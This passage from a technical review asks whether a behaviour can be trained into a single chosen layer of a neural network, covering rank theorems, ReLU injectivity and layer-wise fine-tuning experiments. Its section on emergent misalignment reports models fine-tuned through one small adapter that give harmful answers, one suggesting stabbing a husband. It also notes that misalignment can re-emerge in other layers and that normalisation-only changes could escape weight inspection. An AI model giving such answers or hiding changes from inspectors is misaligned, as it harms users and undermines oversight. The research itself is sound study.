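If both edits have rank at most $R$, each term on the right does too, so the total change has rank at most $2R$. With $L$ layers, the limit is $RL$. So no layer-by-layer scheme can succeed if $R$ is below $\mathrm{rank}(E)/L$. Zeng and Lee proved that setting $R$ to $\mathrm{rank}(E)/L$, rounded up to a whole number, is enough.

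The construction cuts $E$ into $L$ pieces and applies the single-layer formula to each piece in turn, starting at the input. At each step, it treats the layers already edited as part of $B$. Every original weight matrix must be invertible, and the whole map must stay invertible as each piece is added. Random matrices meet both conditions with probability 1.

Suppose the target in the example is $\mathrm{diag}(4, -3)$. Then $E = \mathrm{diag}(2, -6)$, which has rank 2, so a single-layer edit needs rank 2. Changing $W_1$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2, -1)$ and $W_2$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 3)$ also reaches the target, and each of these two edits has rank 1.

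In a 32-layer network of width 4,096, a full-rank change spread evenly across the layers needs rank 128 in each. This doesn't reduce the number of trainable parameters, because the 32 adapters together contain twice as many as one whole matrix. The ranks can also differ between layers, because only their total matters. A single-layer edit is the extreme case, in which one layer has the full rank of 4,096.

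### When a frozen layer loses information

The results so far assume that the frozen layers are invertible. In the next table, the target is the original $\mathrm{diag}(2, -3)$, but one entry of one layer is set to zero.

| $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Editing only layer 1 | Editing only layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2, -1)$ works | $\mathrm{diag}(1, -3)$ works |
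| $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2, -1)$ works | impossible |
| $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ | impossible | $\mathrm{diag}(1, -3)$ works |

In the second row, layer 1 maps both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, but the target requires different outputs for them, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -3)$. Layer 2 receives the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same output whatever its weights are, and so would any number of layers put in its place. As *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) points out for deeper networks, a network can keep all its inputs distinct only if its first $k$ layers do so for every $k$.

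In the third row, layer 1 loses nothing, but layer 2 multiplies the second number by zero, so the second output is 0 whatever layer 1 computes. For the input $(0, 1)$, the target's second output is −3.

In a linear network, editing layer $\ell$ alone can produce $T$ if and only if two conditions hold. $T$ must give the same output for any two inputs that the layers below map to the same value, and the layers above must be able to produce every output of $T$.

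Blocked directions also limit the useful rank of an edit, because changes that read an erased direction or write into a blocked one have no effect. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) gives bounds of this kind for attention. For instance, the best edit to the matrix that determines what an attention head copies never needs a higher rank than the fixed output matrix after it.

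### Tuning only the later layers of a nonlinear network

The ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, turns every negative number into 0, so a layer that uses it can lose information even when its weight matrix is invertible. Suppose a frozen first layer applies ReLU to two numbers. It sends both $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, -2)$ to $(0, 0)$. If the network is supposed to flip both signs before applying ReLU, it should output $(1, 1)$ for the first pair and $(3, 2)$ for the second. The later layers can't produce both outputs, because they receive the same input for each pair.

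A lemma of Zeng and Lee extends this to random networks. They take a network whose layers all have the same number of ReLU units, at least two, and whose weights come at random from continuous distributions. An engineer freezes the first layer and may set the others to anything. The target is a single ReLU layer of the same width. With probability 1, no choice of the later layers makes the network equal to the target on every input. (The target's weight matrix must be invertible. A target that always outputs zero would be easy to match.)

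Their published proof has a gap, though the lemma is true. The proof considers the region of inputs that turns off every unit in the frozen layer, because the layer sends this whole region to zero. Zeng and Lee state that it can lie inside the target's own all-off region only if the two layers have the same weights. But the all-off region of plain ReLU, where both numbers are negative or zero, lies inside the all-off region of a target with the weight matrix

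$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lemma still holds because a ReLU layer also merges inputs when only some of its units are off. Plain ReLU sends both $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ to $(1, 0)$, while this target sends them to $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0)$.

The lemma depends on the frozen layer being narrow. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that a ReLU layer with fewer than twice as many outputs as inputs always maps some different inputs to the same output. When biases are zero, a unit that is active for an input $x$ is inactive for $-x$. To keep all inputs distinct, a layer with $n$ inputs needs at least $n$ active units for $x$ and a different $n$ for $-x$. Twice the width is enough with suitable weights. For example, a layer that outputs $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ loses nothing, because subtracting the second from the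 first gives back $x$.

Layers with random weights need more outputs to keep all inputs distinct. In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, Xie (2026) proved that large layers with normally distributed weights and no biases do this above a sharp threshold, which lies between 4 and 7 outputs per input. Numerical calculations put the threshold near 6.7.

Whether a ReLU layer loses information also depends on its inputs. ReLU loses nothing if the numbers it receives are always positive, and a large enough bias can make them positive whenever the inputs are bounded. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) therefore analyses the weights, biases and input domain together, and gives numerical methods for checking a particular layer. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so it never maps two inputs to the same output if the weight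 matrix is invertible. However, Puthawala and colleagues warn that recovering the inputs can be unstable when the shrinkage is severe.

The lemma also requires exact equality, whereas a close match is usually enough in engineering. According to *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020), a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired even if that layer's weights (apart from its biases) are random and fixed, provided the layer has enough units. This may be impractical. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that approximating even one ReLU unit with random ones can require either the number of units or the size of the output weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

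Their own result is more encouraging. They study networks in which a fraction of the hidden units are trainable and the rest stay random. In one case with five-dimensional inputs and random weights poorly matched to the task, making about 4.1% of the units trainable improved their error bound by 90% as much as full training would. The bound is on the best achievable error, and actual errors may change differently as more units are made trainable.

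Tuning only an early layer can also fail, as in the third row of the table. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves two results for two-layer ReLU networks. If the inputs are distorted by an invertible matrix, new first-layer weights can always undo the distortion, but new last-layer weights may not be able to. If the correct outputs are all multiplied by a constant, the last layer can always adapt, but the first may not be able to. For example, ReLU never produces negative numbers, so if the last layer adds up its inputs with positive weights, no change to the first layer can flip the output from positive to negative.

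### Small changes in every layer

Exact matches become possible again, even for random networks, if every layer may change a little. Zeng and Lee extended their rank result to ReLU networks by using large biases to switch the nonlinearity off. For any $x$ above −10,

$$\max(0,\ x + 10) - 10 = x,$$

so if the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias keeps the unit on and the next layer's bias can subtract the shift. A stack of ReLU layers then behaves like a linear network with one ReLU at the end, and the earlier construction applies. To imitate a target with several layers, Zeng and Lee divide the frozen network into equal stacks, one for each target layer.

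If both networks are random and $D$ units wide, and each stack has $m$ layers, adapters of rank $D/m$ (rounded up) are enough. For example, a random 8-layer network of width 4,096 can reproduce a random 2-layer network of the same width with adapters of rank 1,024. These adapters have about twice as many trainable weights as the target network has weights.

When the target has only one layer, a more general version of the theorem allows the whole edit to be made in a single weight matrix. This nearly means that any layer can be used, but the construction still resets the biases of the other layers to keep their ReLUs on. Zeng and Lee also prove that adapters of about half the embedding size, placed mainly on the attention matrices, can turn one transformer into another of the same size. They left out residual connections to make the analysis manageable, so this theorem doesn't cover standard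 language models.

It's even possible to leave every weight matrix alone. After rescaling the activations, batch normalisation and similar steps multiply each unit by its own trainable scale and add its own trainable shift. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that these scales and shifts are enough to turn a random network into any smaller one. If the target has $l$ ReLU layers of width $d$, the random network needs $2l$ layers, alternately $d^2$ and $d$ units wide. With probability 1, some choice of scales and shifts makes the two networks agree on every input of length at most 1. (The target's matrices must not stretch any vector.)

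The idea is to use two random layers to imitate one target layer. Call their matrices $U$ and $V$, with $V$ applied first, and let the shifts keep the ReLUs between them on. Apart from a constant, the pair computes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d^2} \gamma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the scale of the $k$-th middle unit, $u_k$ is the $k$-th column of $U$, and $v_k^{\top}$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The target matrix has $d^2$ entries, and there are $d^2$ scales to choose. Matching the entries gives $d^2$ linear equations in $d^2$ unknowns, and with random $U$ and $V$ these have a solution with probability 1.

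To imitate a network 64 units wide, the random network has to be 4,096 units wide in every other layer. Giannou and colleagues showed that with residual connections, the random network can be narrower if it is deeper. At the other extreme, it is only 64 units wide but needs 65 layers for each target layer. Both versions adjust scales and shifts throughout the network, so the theorem doesn't show that adjusting one chosen layer would be enough. It does show that fine-tuning could completely change a network's behaviour without changing its large weight matrices, so an inspector who compared only those matrices would miss the change.

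### What residual connections preserve

A residual layer computes $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. If the two layers in the table were residual, both impossible cases would become possible. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ erases the second number when it acts alone, but adding the input to its output gives $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, which is invertible. Similarly, $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, so layer 1's second number gets through.

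A residual layer loses information only if what it adds cancels a difference that was already there. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(2, -1)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(3, 0)$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert (x + g(x)) - (y + g(y)) \rVert \ \ge\ \lVert x - y \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert,$$

so the layer can't merge them if $g$ changes by less than its input does. Trained layers needn't satisfy this condition, but exact cancellation is a much more special event than a ReLU receiving a negative number.

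Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every possible prompt a different final vector at its last position. Their proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. One example of weights that give the two prompts different vectors rules out the first possibility. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends to all pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient training doesn't push the weights into the set where the distance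 is zero. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts had the same final vector.

The ReLU width results don't contradict this, because they concern all real-valued inputs, whereas a model's prompts form a finite set. Since a model computes its final vector from the activations at any earlier layer, those activations must also determine the prompt. A frozen layer in a language model therefore shouldn't lose information about the input in the way that $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ does.

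Rounding can weaken the guarantee. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Distinct activations may still be hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats efficient computation as the difficult part of reconstructing a prompt, since exactly one answer is correct. A single layer that has to extract a fact about the prompt has the same problem, with far less computation available.

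### What width and remaining depth rule out

Even if no information is lost, the number of units in a layer limits what it can compute. For a single input number, the graph of a weighted sum of $k$ ReLU units has at most $k$ bends and so at most $k + 1$ straight pieces. Two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 at its midpoint and stretch it back to full length. Ten such layers in a row produce a zigzag with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pieces. If an engineer may train only one layer and the frozen layers around it are linear, that layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same zigzag.

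Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that in any ReLU network with $m$ inputs and $n$ hidden layers of $k$ units each, the number of patterns of active and inactive units grows no faster than $k^{mn}$. Depth appears in the exponent and width only in the base, so making up for fewer layers can require much wider ones.

The same trade-off applies to language models. Suppose a model should name the country where a given person was born, and its frozen layers provide neither the birthplace nor the country. A trainable layer near the middle could look up the birthplace, and the existing later layers could then find the country. A trainable last layer would have no later layers to do that second step, so it would need to store each person's country directly.

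Frozen nonlinear layers above the trainable one can therefore extend what it can do. Raghu and colleagues found that in random networks with large enough weights, a path through input space grows exponentially longer as it passes through the layers, so a small change to an early layer affects the output more than a similar change to a late one. Based on this and related results, *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) suggests that a layer's expressive power depends on how many layers follow it. But later layers that amplify every change also amplify unwanted ones, and may be unable to produce the particular output an engineer wants.

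### Suitable weights can exist without training finding them

The theorems about LoRA and normalisation show that suitable weights exist. Zeng and Lee say they do not address whether training would find those weights or whether the resulting network would work on new data, and Giannou and colleagues say their theorems involve no training.

Even a single ReLU unit can fail to learn a function it can represent. Suppose the unit computes $\max(0, wx + b)$, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is $x$. Setting $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ fits the target exactly. But if training starts at $w = 1$ and $b = -5$, the unit outputs 0 for every input, and slightly changing $w$ or $b$ doesn't change that, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move.

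Training can also be possible but impractically slow. In the linear example with 0.003 in layer 2, layer 1's second weight has to change from 1 to −1,000. Its gradient contains a factor of 0.003, and each unit of change in the weight moves the output by only 0.003. At a given small learning rate, reducing the error therefore takes about $1/0.003^2$, or 111,000, times as many steps as it would by training layer 2 instead.

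The choice of layer affects how hard it is to find suitable weights. If only the final weights are trainable and the error is a sum of squares, the problem is linear least squares, which standard methods solve directly. Training hidden units is generally a non-convex problem, as He and colleagues note, so a gradient method may stop at a poor solution. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) adds that each block of a residual network could, with enough capacity, supply whatever is still missing from the output of the blocks before it. Ordinary training measures only the final error, so it gives intermediate blocks no explicit signal to do this.

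Trained adapters can also do better than hand-built ones. Zeng and Lee compared the two in networks 16 units wide. In the ReLU networks, training did better when the rank was too low for an exact match, probably because the hand-built construction unnecessarily reproduces the target's intermediate activations. Their theorem bounds the error at such low ranks but doesn't analyse any training method. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) studies the error that gradient-based training reaches at each rank.

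Allowing more layers to change never removes a solution, but it can make training less likely to find one. Lee, Chen and colleagues proved this for certain two-layer linear networks fine-tuned on a small dataset whose inputs contain a few new directions. Training only the first layer reaches zero error on the new task, including on inputs outside the dataset. Training both layers gives a higher error throughout training, because the last layer shifts to fit the few examples and no longer matches what the first layer does with inputs they don't cover.

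## Can a behaviour be trained into one chosen layer in practice?

Suitable weights often exist in a single layer, but training may not find them. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Training one layer with all the others frozen shows whether that layer is enough. Freezing a group of layers and training the rest shows whether the network can learn without changing that group. The two tests can give different results for the same layer. If layer 10 and layer 20 can each learn a task alone, the network can still learn it when either one is frozen.

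### Different changes suit different layers

In 2022, Lee and colleagues showed that the best layers to retrain when adapting an image classifier to new data depend on how the data has changed. They trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest, a method they called surgical fine-tuning. When the new images were corrupted versions of the old ones, training the first block worked best, and it beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average. When familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as different kinds of vegetable, a middle block worked best. When the images stayed the same but their relation to the labels changed, training the last layer worked best. Engineers have often retrained only the last few layers, on the theory that the earlier features will carry over, but these results show that this is often the wrong choice.

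The best layers to train can differ between datasets. On medical images from new hospitals, training only the embedding layer (the first step of the network) gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training the whole network and 87.5% for training the last three layers. On satellite photographs, the order reversed. Training the last three layers gave 44.9%, the whole network 38.9%, and the embedding layer 36.0%, which was barely better than no training.

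Training the whole network did worse mainly because the new datasets were small, and the first block's advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues added data. Whole-network training failed most severely when they adapted a classifier to a stream of unlabelled, corrupted photographs. Accuracy was 46.5% before adaptation, 49.0% when only the first block was trained, and 1.8% when every layer was trained.

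In these experiments, the best layer depended on which part of the network's processing had become wrong. The shortcuts that Tsoy and Konstantinov studied were also in different blocks for different datasets.

### One layer of a robot policy at a time

Some behaviours depend much less on which layer is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained each of 36 layers of a robot policy on its own. The policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. Its 18-layer language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and its 18-layer "action expert" produces the next ten movements. Information passes from the backbone to the action expert, but not back.

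The training used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. At each step the policy proposes several sequences of movements. A small "edit" network adjusts them, and a "critic" network, which learns to predict reward, picks one for the robot to carry out. The chosen layer of the policy then trains on the stored movements. It is given a stored movement mixed with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. At run time, the policy can then start from pure noise and remove it in steps. The reward therefore affects the layer only indirectly, by influencing which movements the robot makes and stores.

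Jia and colleagues tested single-layer training of π0.5 on five simulated tasks. Training only layer 14 of the action expert (counting from zero) did about as well as training all 36 layers, and better on three of the tasks. That layer has 23.6 million weights, or 0.98% of those changed by full training. Several neighbouring layers did about as well. On Task 79, final success ranged from 88.00% to 95.33% depending on which action layer was trained, and from 48.67% to 92.89% across the backbone layers.

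Each of these figures averages 450 attempts (three training runs, three late checkpoints per run, 50 attempts per checkpoint). With that many attempts, chance could explain much of the seven-point spread among the action layers, but not the 44-point spread in the backbone. So the skill could be trained into almost any action layer, but in the backbone the choice of layer mattered a great deal.

The edit network and the critic also learned during training, so they might have accounted for most of the whole system's success. Jia and colleagues checked this for layer 14 by running the policy without them. The policy alone improved on all five tasks and matched the complete system on Task 79. The poor backbone results also suggest that the edit network and the critic were not responsible for most of the success. The policy had succeeded on 40–60% of attempts before training, so a final score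 of 48.67% is no clear improvement, even though the edit network and the critic had trained as usual.

Training one layer also changed what other layers did. On one task, Jia and colleagues measured how much the policy attended to images, language and its own planned movements. After they trained a single action layer, the frozen layers above it attended more to movements and less to language, much as they did after full training. The new skill would therefore show up in the activations of many layers, even though only one layer's weights had changed.

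Different parts of the layer could also learn the skill. Within layer 14, Jia and colleagues trained only the attention weights, only the feed-forward network, or only the normalisation weights. On one task, all three versions succeeded on more than 99% of attempts. On another, they came within 3.56 percentage points of the result from training the whole layer.

Single-layer training also roughly matched full training in two other robot models, MolmoAct2 and GR00T-N1.6, but the researchers tried only one late action layer in each. They then trained layer 14 of π0.5 on a real robot arm, which had to put scissors in a box, insert a screw, and cut open a taped carton. The arm started with 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, and a person could correct it during training. Average success rose from 53% to 100%, or 30 out of 30 attempts on each task, the same as for full training. Thirty attempts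 is a small test, since a policy that fails 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all thirty.

### Why the learning rule matters

Whether a layer can learn a task also depends on how the training algorithm decides what to change. The usual method of passing gradients back through the layers, called backpropagation, takes a lot of memory. A cheaper alternative, zeroth-order optimisation, only runs the network forwards. It nudges all the trainable weights $\theta$ in a random direction $z$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two errors:

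$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge. The weights move away from $z$ if the error went up and towards $z$ if it went down.

In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the layers of LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer language model, one at a time, using either ordinary gradients or forward passes only. With ordinary gradients, training most layers clearly improved the model, and no single layer was consistently best. With forward passes only, training most layers helped little or not at all. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, only 4 of the 32 layers improved the model at all. But training layer 1 alone worked about as well as training every layer by the same method, and layer 1 was the best layer on all three tasks on which the layers were compared.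 In Qwen3-8B, another language model, the best layer was layer 6.

The formula explains part of the difference. If $\epsilon$ is small, $\hat g$ is approximately $(g \cdot z)\,z$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $z$ is the random direction. The average of this estimate over many random directions is $g$, but any single estimate is mostly noise. Suppose the error depends on only the first of two weights, so that $g = (1, 0)$, and the random direction is $(0.5, 2)$. The estimate is then $0.5 \times (0.5, 2) = (0.25, 1)$, which moves the irrelevant weight four times as far as the relevant one.

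The problem grows with the number of weights. If $z$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries with variance 1, the expected squared length of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 \approx (d+2)\,\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

A layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 200 million weights, so training without backpropagation has to take extremely small steps to keep noise from overwhelming the signal. A layer whose weights only weakly affect the error may then barely improve before training ends. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it gives even such a layer an accurate direction in which to change its weights, and common optimisers enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients.

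Yu and colleagues disturbed each layer at random and measured how much the error changed. Disturbing layer 1 had a strong effect, as this account predicts, but disturbing layer 30 also had a noticeable effect, even though that layer learned poorly. They suggest that position matters too, because a change made early in the residual stream passes through all the remaining layers. In both models, the best layer was also the first one with extreme activations, more than a thousand times the average size, so engineers can find it without training anything.

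Two cautions apply. Yu and colleagues used the same settings for every layer in the forward-only sweep, so some of the layers that failed might have learned with larger steps or more time. And the best layer was only good by the standards of its method, as these averages over nine language tasks show:

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.29 | 75.62 |
| Forward passes only, all layers | 71.87 | 84.52 |
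| Forward passes only, best layer | 72.44 | 85.67 |
| Ordinary gradients, all layers | 81.37 | 88.36 |

The sweep with ordinary gradients shows that LLaMA2-7B can store new behaviour in more than one place. The limit to one place in the forward-only sweep came mostly from the learning rule.

### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Two layers that can each learn a task may learn different ways of doing it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with even fewer trained parameters. They froze all the weights of a language model and trained a single steering vector, a fixed list of a few thousand numbers added to the residual stream after one chosen layer. They used reinforcement learning to make correct answers to mathematics problems more likely, and repeated the training at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It.

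At most layers, the vector improved average scores on six mathematics tests. Several single vectors matched a full set of vectors, one at every layer, when the models always chose the most likely token, but none did when the models chose each token partly at random. Vectors at a few layers did worse than those at neighbouring layers for incidental reasons. For example, Sinii and colleagues traced weak results at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model to a normalisation step in layer 25.

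The vector at the last layer of the Qwen model closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one, mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without changing the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely, and the benefit was smaller.

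The Qwen model's vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the feed-forward network of the final layer. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too soon. Sinii and colleagues also found that vectors at early layers do not simply turn into the later ones as they pass through the network. The changes the early vectors produced were nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers.

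Whether the behaviour moved between layers therefore depends on how precisely we define it. Getting more problems right moved to most layers, but doing so by opening with a particular word occurred mainly in the last layer. Test scores alone would not distinguish these two behaviours, which might fail in different circumstances.

### Misalignment from a single adapter

Single-layer training can also produce unintended behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area behaves badly in unrelated ones. In the original demonstration, from 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

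Later experimenters reproduced this in a Qwen coding model with 64 layers by training a LoRA adapter in one layer. They tried layers 21, 31, 41 and 51 separately, with adapters of rank 4 and rank 32, and used another language model to rate the answers for alignment and coherence. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, one misaligned model suggested stabbing him. The effect was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at 31, and almost absent at 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32.

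All the adapters also made the model less coherent, especially the one at layer 21, which sometimes produced code in reply to questions that didn't call for any. Some answers therefore got low ratings because they were incoherent rather than harmful. The experimenters read the answers to make sure that some were both coherent and harmful. They tested only four layers, so the results can't show where the effect stops. Depth alone also doesn't explain why the effect was weaker at layer 31 than at the tested layers on either side.

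Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with an even smaller change, a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output of the matrix it modifies, and the multiple depends on the input. They judged the model by 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded the most confused answers.

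Rao and colleagues also found that the effect depends on superficial details of the data, such as the length of the answers. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and further risky advice did not bring the problem back. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. If training fails to produce a behaviour in some layer, the cause might likewise be the training data and not the layer.

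Even when developers let every layer change, training may tend to use the same places in different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention step) by their link to misalignment in several fine-tuned models. Three locations were in the top five for every model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to close off such a preferred route. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice while watching its activations after layer 20. They described those activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into tens of thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They then selected a small set of features that passed two tests. Strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. (For some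 features the directions were reversed.)

During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features became more active than in the original model,

$$\sum_k \max(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{original}})^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$. For the reversed features, they penalised decreases instead. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, a strong penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. The model still learned to give the bad advice it was trained on, with a 4% drop in performance, and incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common.

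When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, the protection weakened and misalignment returned. Their evidence suggests that the model had started to produce it through other features or other layers. Emergent misalignment usually develops in the layers where training produces it most easily, but with enough training it can apparently develop elsewhere. The inspector in the first section, who hoped to examine only a few layers, could therefore miss it.

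### Layers where training fails

In other experiments, some layers learned badly even with ordinary gradients. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided OLMo2 language models into five segments by depth and trained LoRA adapters in only some of them. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with adapters only in the second segment from the input, and 28% with adapters throughout. Training only the first or last segment gave poor results. The 1-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 13.5% with adapters only in the last segment, and 19% with adapters throughout.

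Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on a test of recognising toxic text when they split the 13-billion-parameter model more finely, into ten segments. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the tenth.

When all the layers could change, the last ones changed most, yet they were the worst to train alone. The size of the weight changes was therefore a misleading guide to which layers mattered, as it was when Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset layers in image classifiers. However, the mathematics scores are a weak basis for general conclusions. The 32-billion-parameter model's best score was 32%, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's 37.5%, so the training recipe probably limited the larger model's performance.

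Experiments on translation gave almost the opposite result. In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained each layer of a language model separately on pairs of translated sentences. Training the middle layers made translation worse, with the largest drop at layer 20. They therefore froze the middle of the model and trained the four layers nearest the input, then the fifteen nearest the output. With this recipe, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for translation into Swahili rose from 3.49 to 18.60 on spBLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

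These two results are compatible, because the models, tasks and training methods all differed. Together they show that the middle layers are neither always the best place to put new behaviour nor always the worst.

Choosing several layers to train is easier than choosing one, but the choice still matters. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) trained adapters in half the layers of several models, picking the layers whose outputs differed most from their inputs. In DeBERTa, a small language model, these adapters averaged 88.23 on a set of language tests, almost as high as the 88.50 for adapters in every layer. Adapters in the same number of layers chosen by an older method averaged only 80.82.

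### Freezing a region

All these experiments ask whether the trained layers are enough. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, asked whether particular layers are necessary. They divided a model that answers questions about images into early, middle and late thirds, and froze one third at a time during reinforcement learning. They concluded that the gains depend on changes to the later layers, and that freezing the late third eliminates them. That would be strong evidence against free placement, but their own scores don't support it:

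| Layers frozen during reinforcement learning | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| None | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early third | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late third | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black rectangle in its place. The vision-to-reasoning score counts questions the model answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. The reasoning score comes from mathematics problems without images.

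With the late third frozen, the model kept the entire eight-point gain in reasoning and six of the eight points in vision-to-reasoning. The largest loss in the table was in vision, with the middle third frozen, but ordinary reinforcement learning had not improved vision. Results were also mixed on three standard benchmarks. On MathVision, for example, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score from 18.4 to 14.1, while the version with frozen late layers scored 16.8. All the scores in the table are whole numbers, which suggests that each may be based on about a hundred questions. If so, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

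Li and colleagues also copied layers trained with reinforcement learning into models that had not had it. Copying the middle and late thirds together improved reasoning and vision-to-reasoning scores in all three model families tested, which supports their view that useful changes occur there. In one family, though, copying only the early third raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, compared with 61 from copying the other two thirds together and 62 for the model that had undergone reinforcement learning throughout. These experiments show that the later layers can carry some of the improvement, but not that it has to be there.

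### Which behaviours moved

Robot manipulation could be trained into the widest choice of layers, at least among the action layers. Vectors at most layers of two language models improved mathematical answers, though by different means, and emergent misalignment could be produced at three of the four layers tested in the 64-layer model. Corrections for damaged images worked best near the input, and corrections for changed labels worked best near the output. Gao and colleagues could not train translation into the middle layers of the model they tested. Forward-only training allowed the least choice of layer, but because of the method rather than the behaviour being trained.

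Almost all the networks already had most of the ability they needed. π0.5 could complete each simulated task about half the time before the experiment. The Qwen mathematics model could solve many more problems once its answer began with "To", so the last-layer vector didn't have to add much mathematical ability. Language models have usually been trained on enough harmful text to produce more of it. In such cases, the trained layer only has to make the network use an ability that the frozen layers already supply, and many layers may be able to do that.

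Building a new ability inside one layer is harder, because of the limits on width and depth described earlier, and these experiments give little evidence about whether it can be done. Jia and colleagues, for example, chose simulated tasks with a starting success rate of 40–60%. If the robot always failed at a task, it would have no successful movements to learn from, whichever layer they trained.

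## What do layer-by-layer measurements show, and where do they mislead?

Training one layer at a time takes a lot of compute, so most claims about where a behaviour sits come from measuring a finished network. Researchers probe each layer, compare its weights with those of another version of the network, remove it, swap it with another layer, patch its activations, or add a steering vector to them. Each method gives every layer a score, and the scores usually peak at some layer. The meaning of that peak depends on the method, and two methods can find peaks at different layers without either being wrong.

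### Probe accuracy

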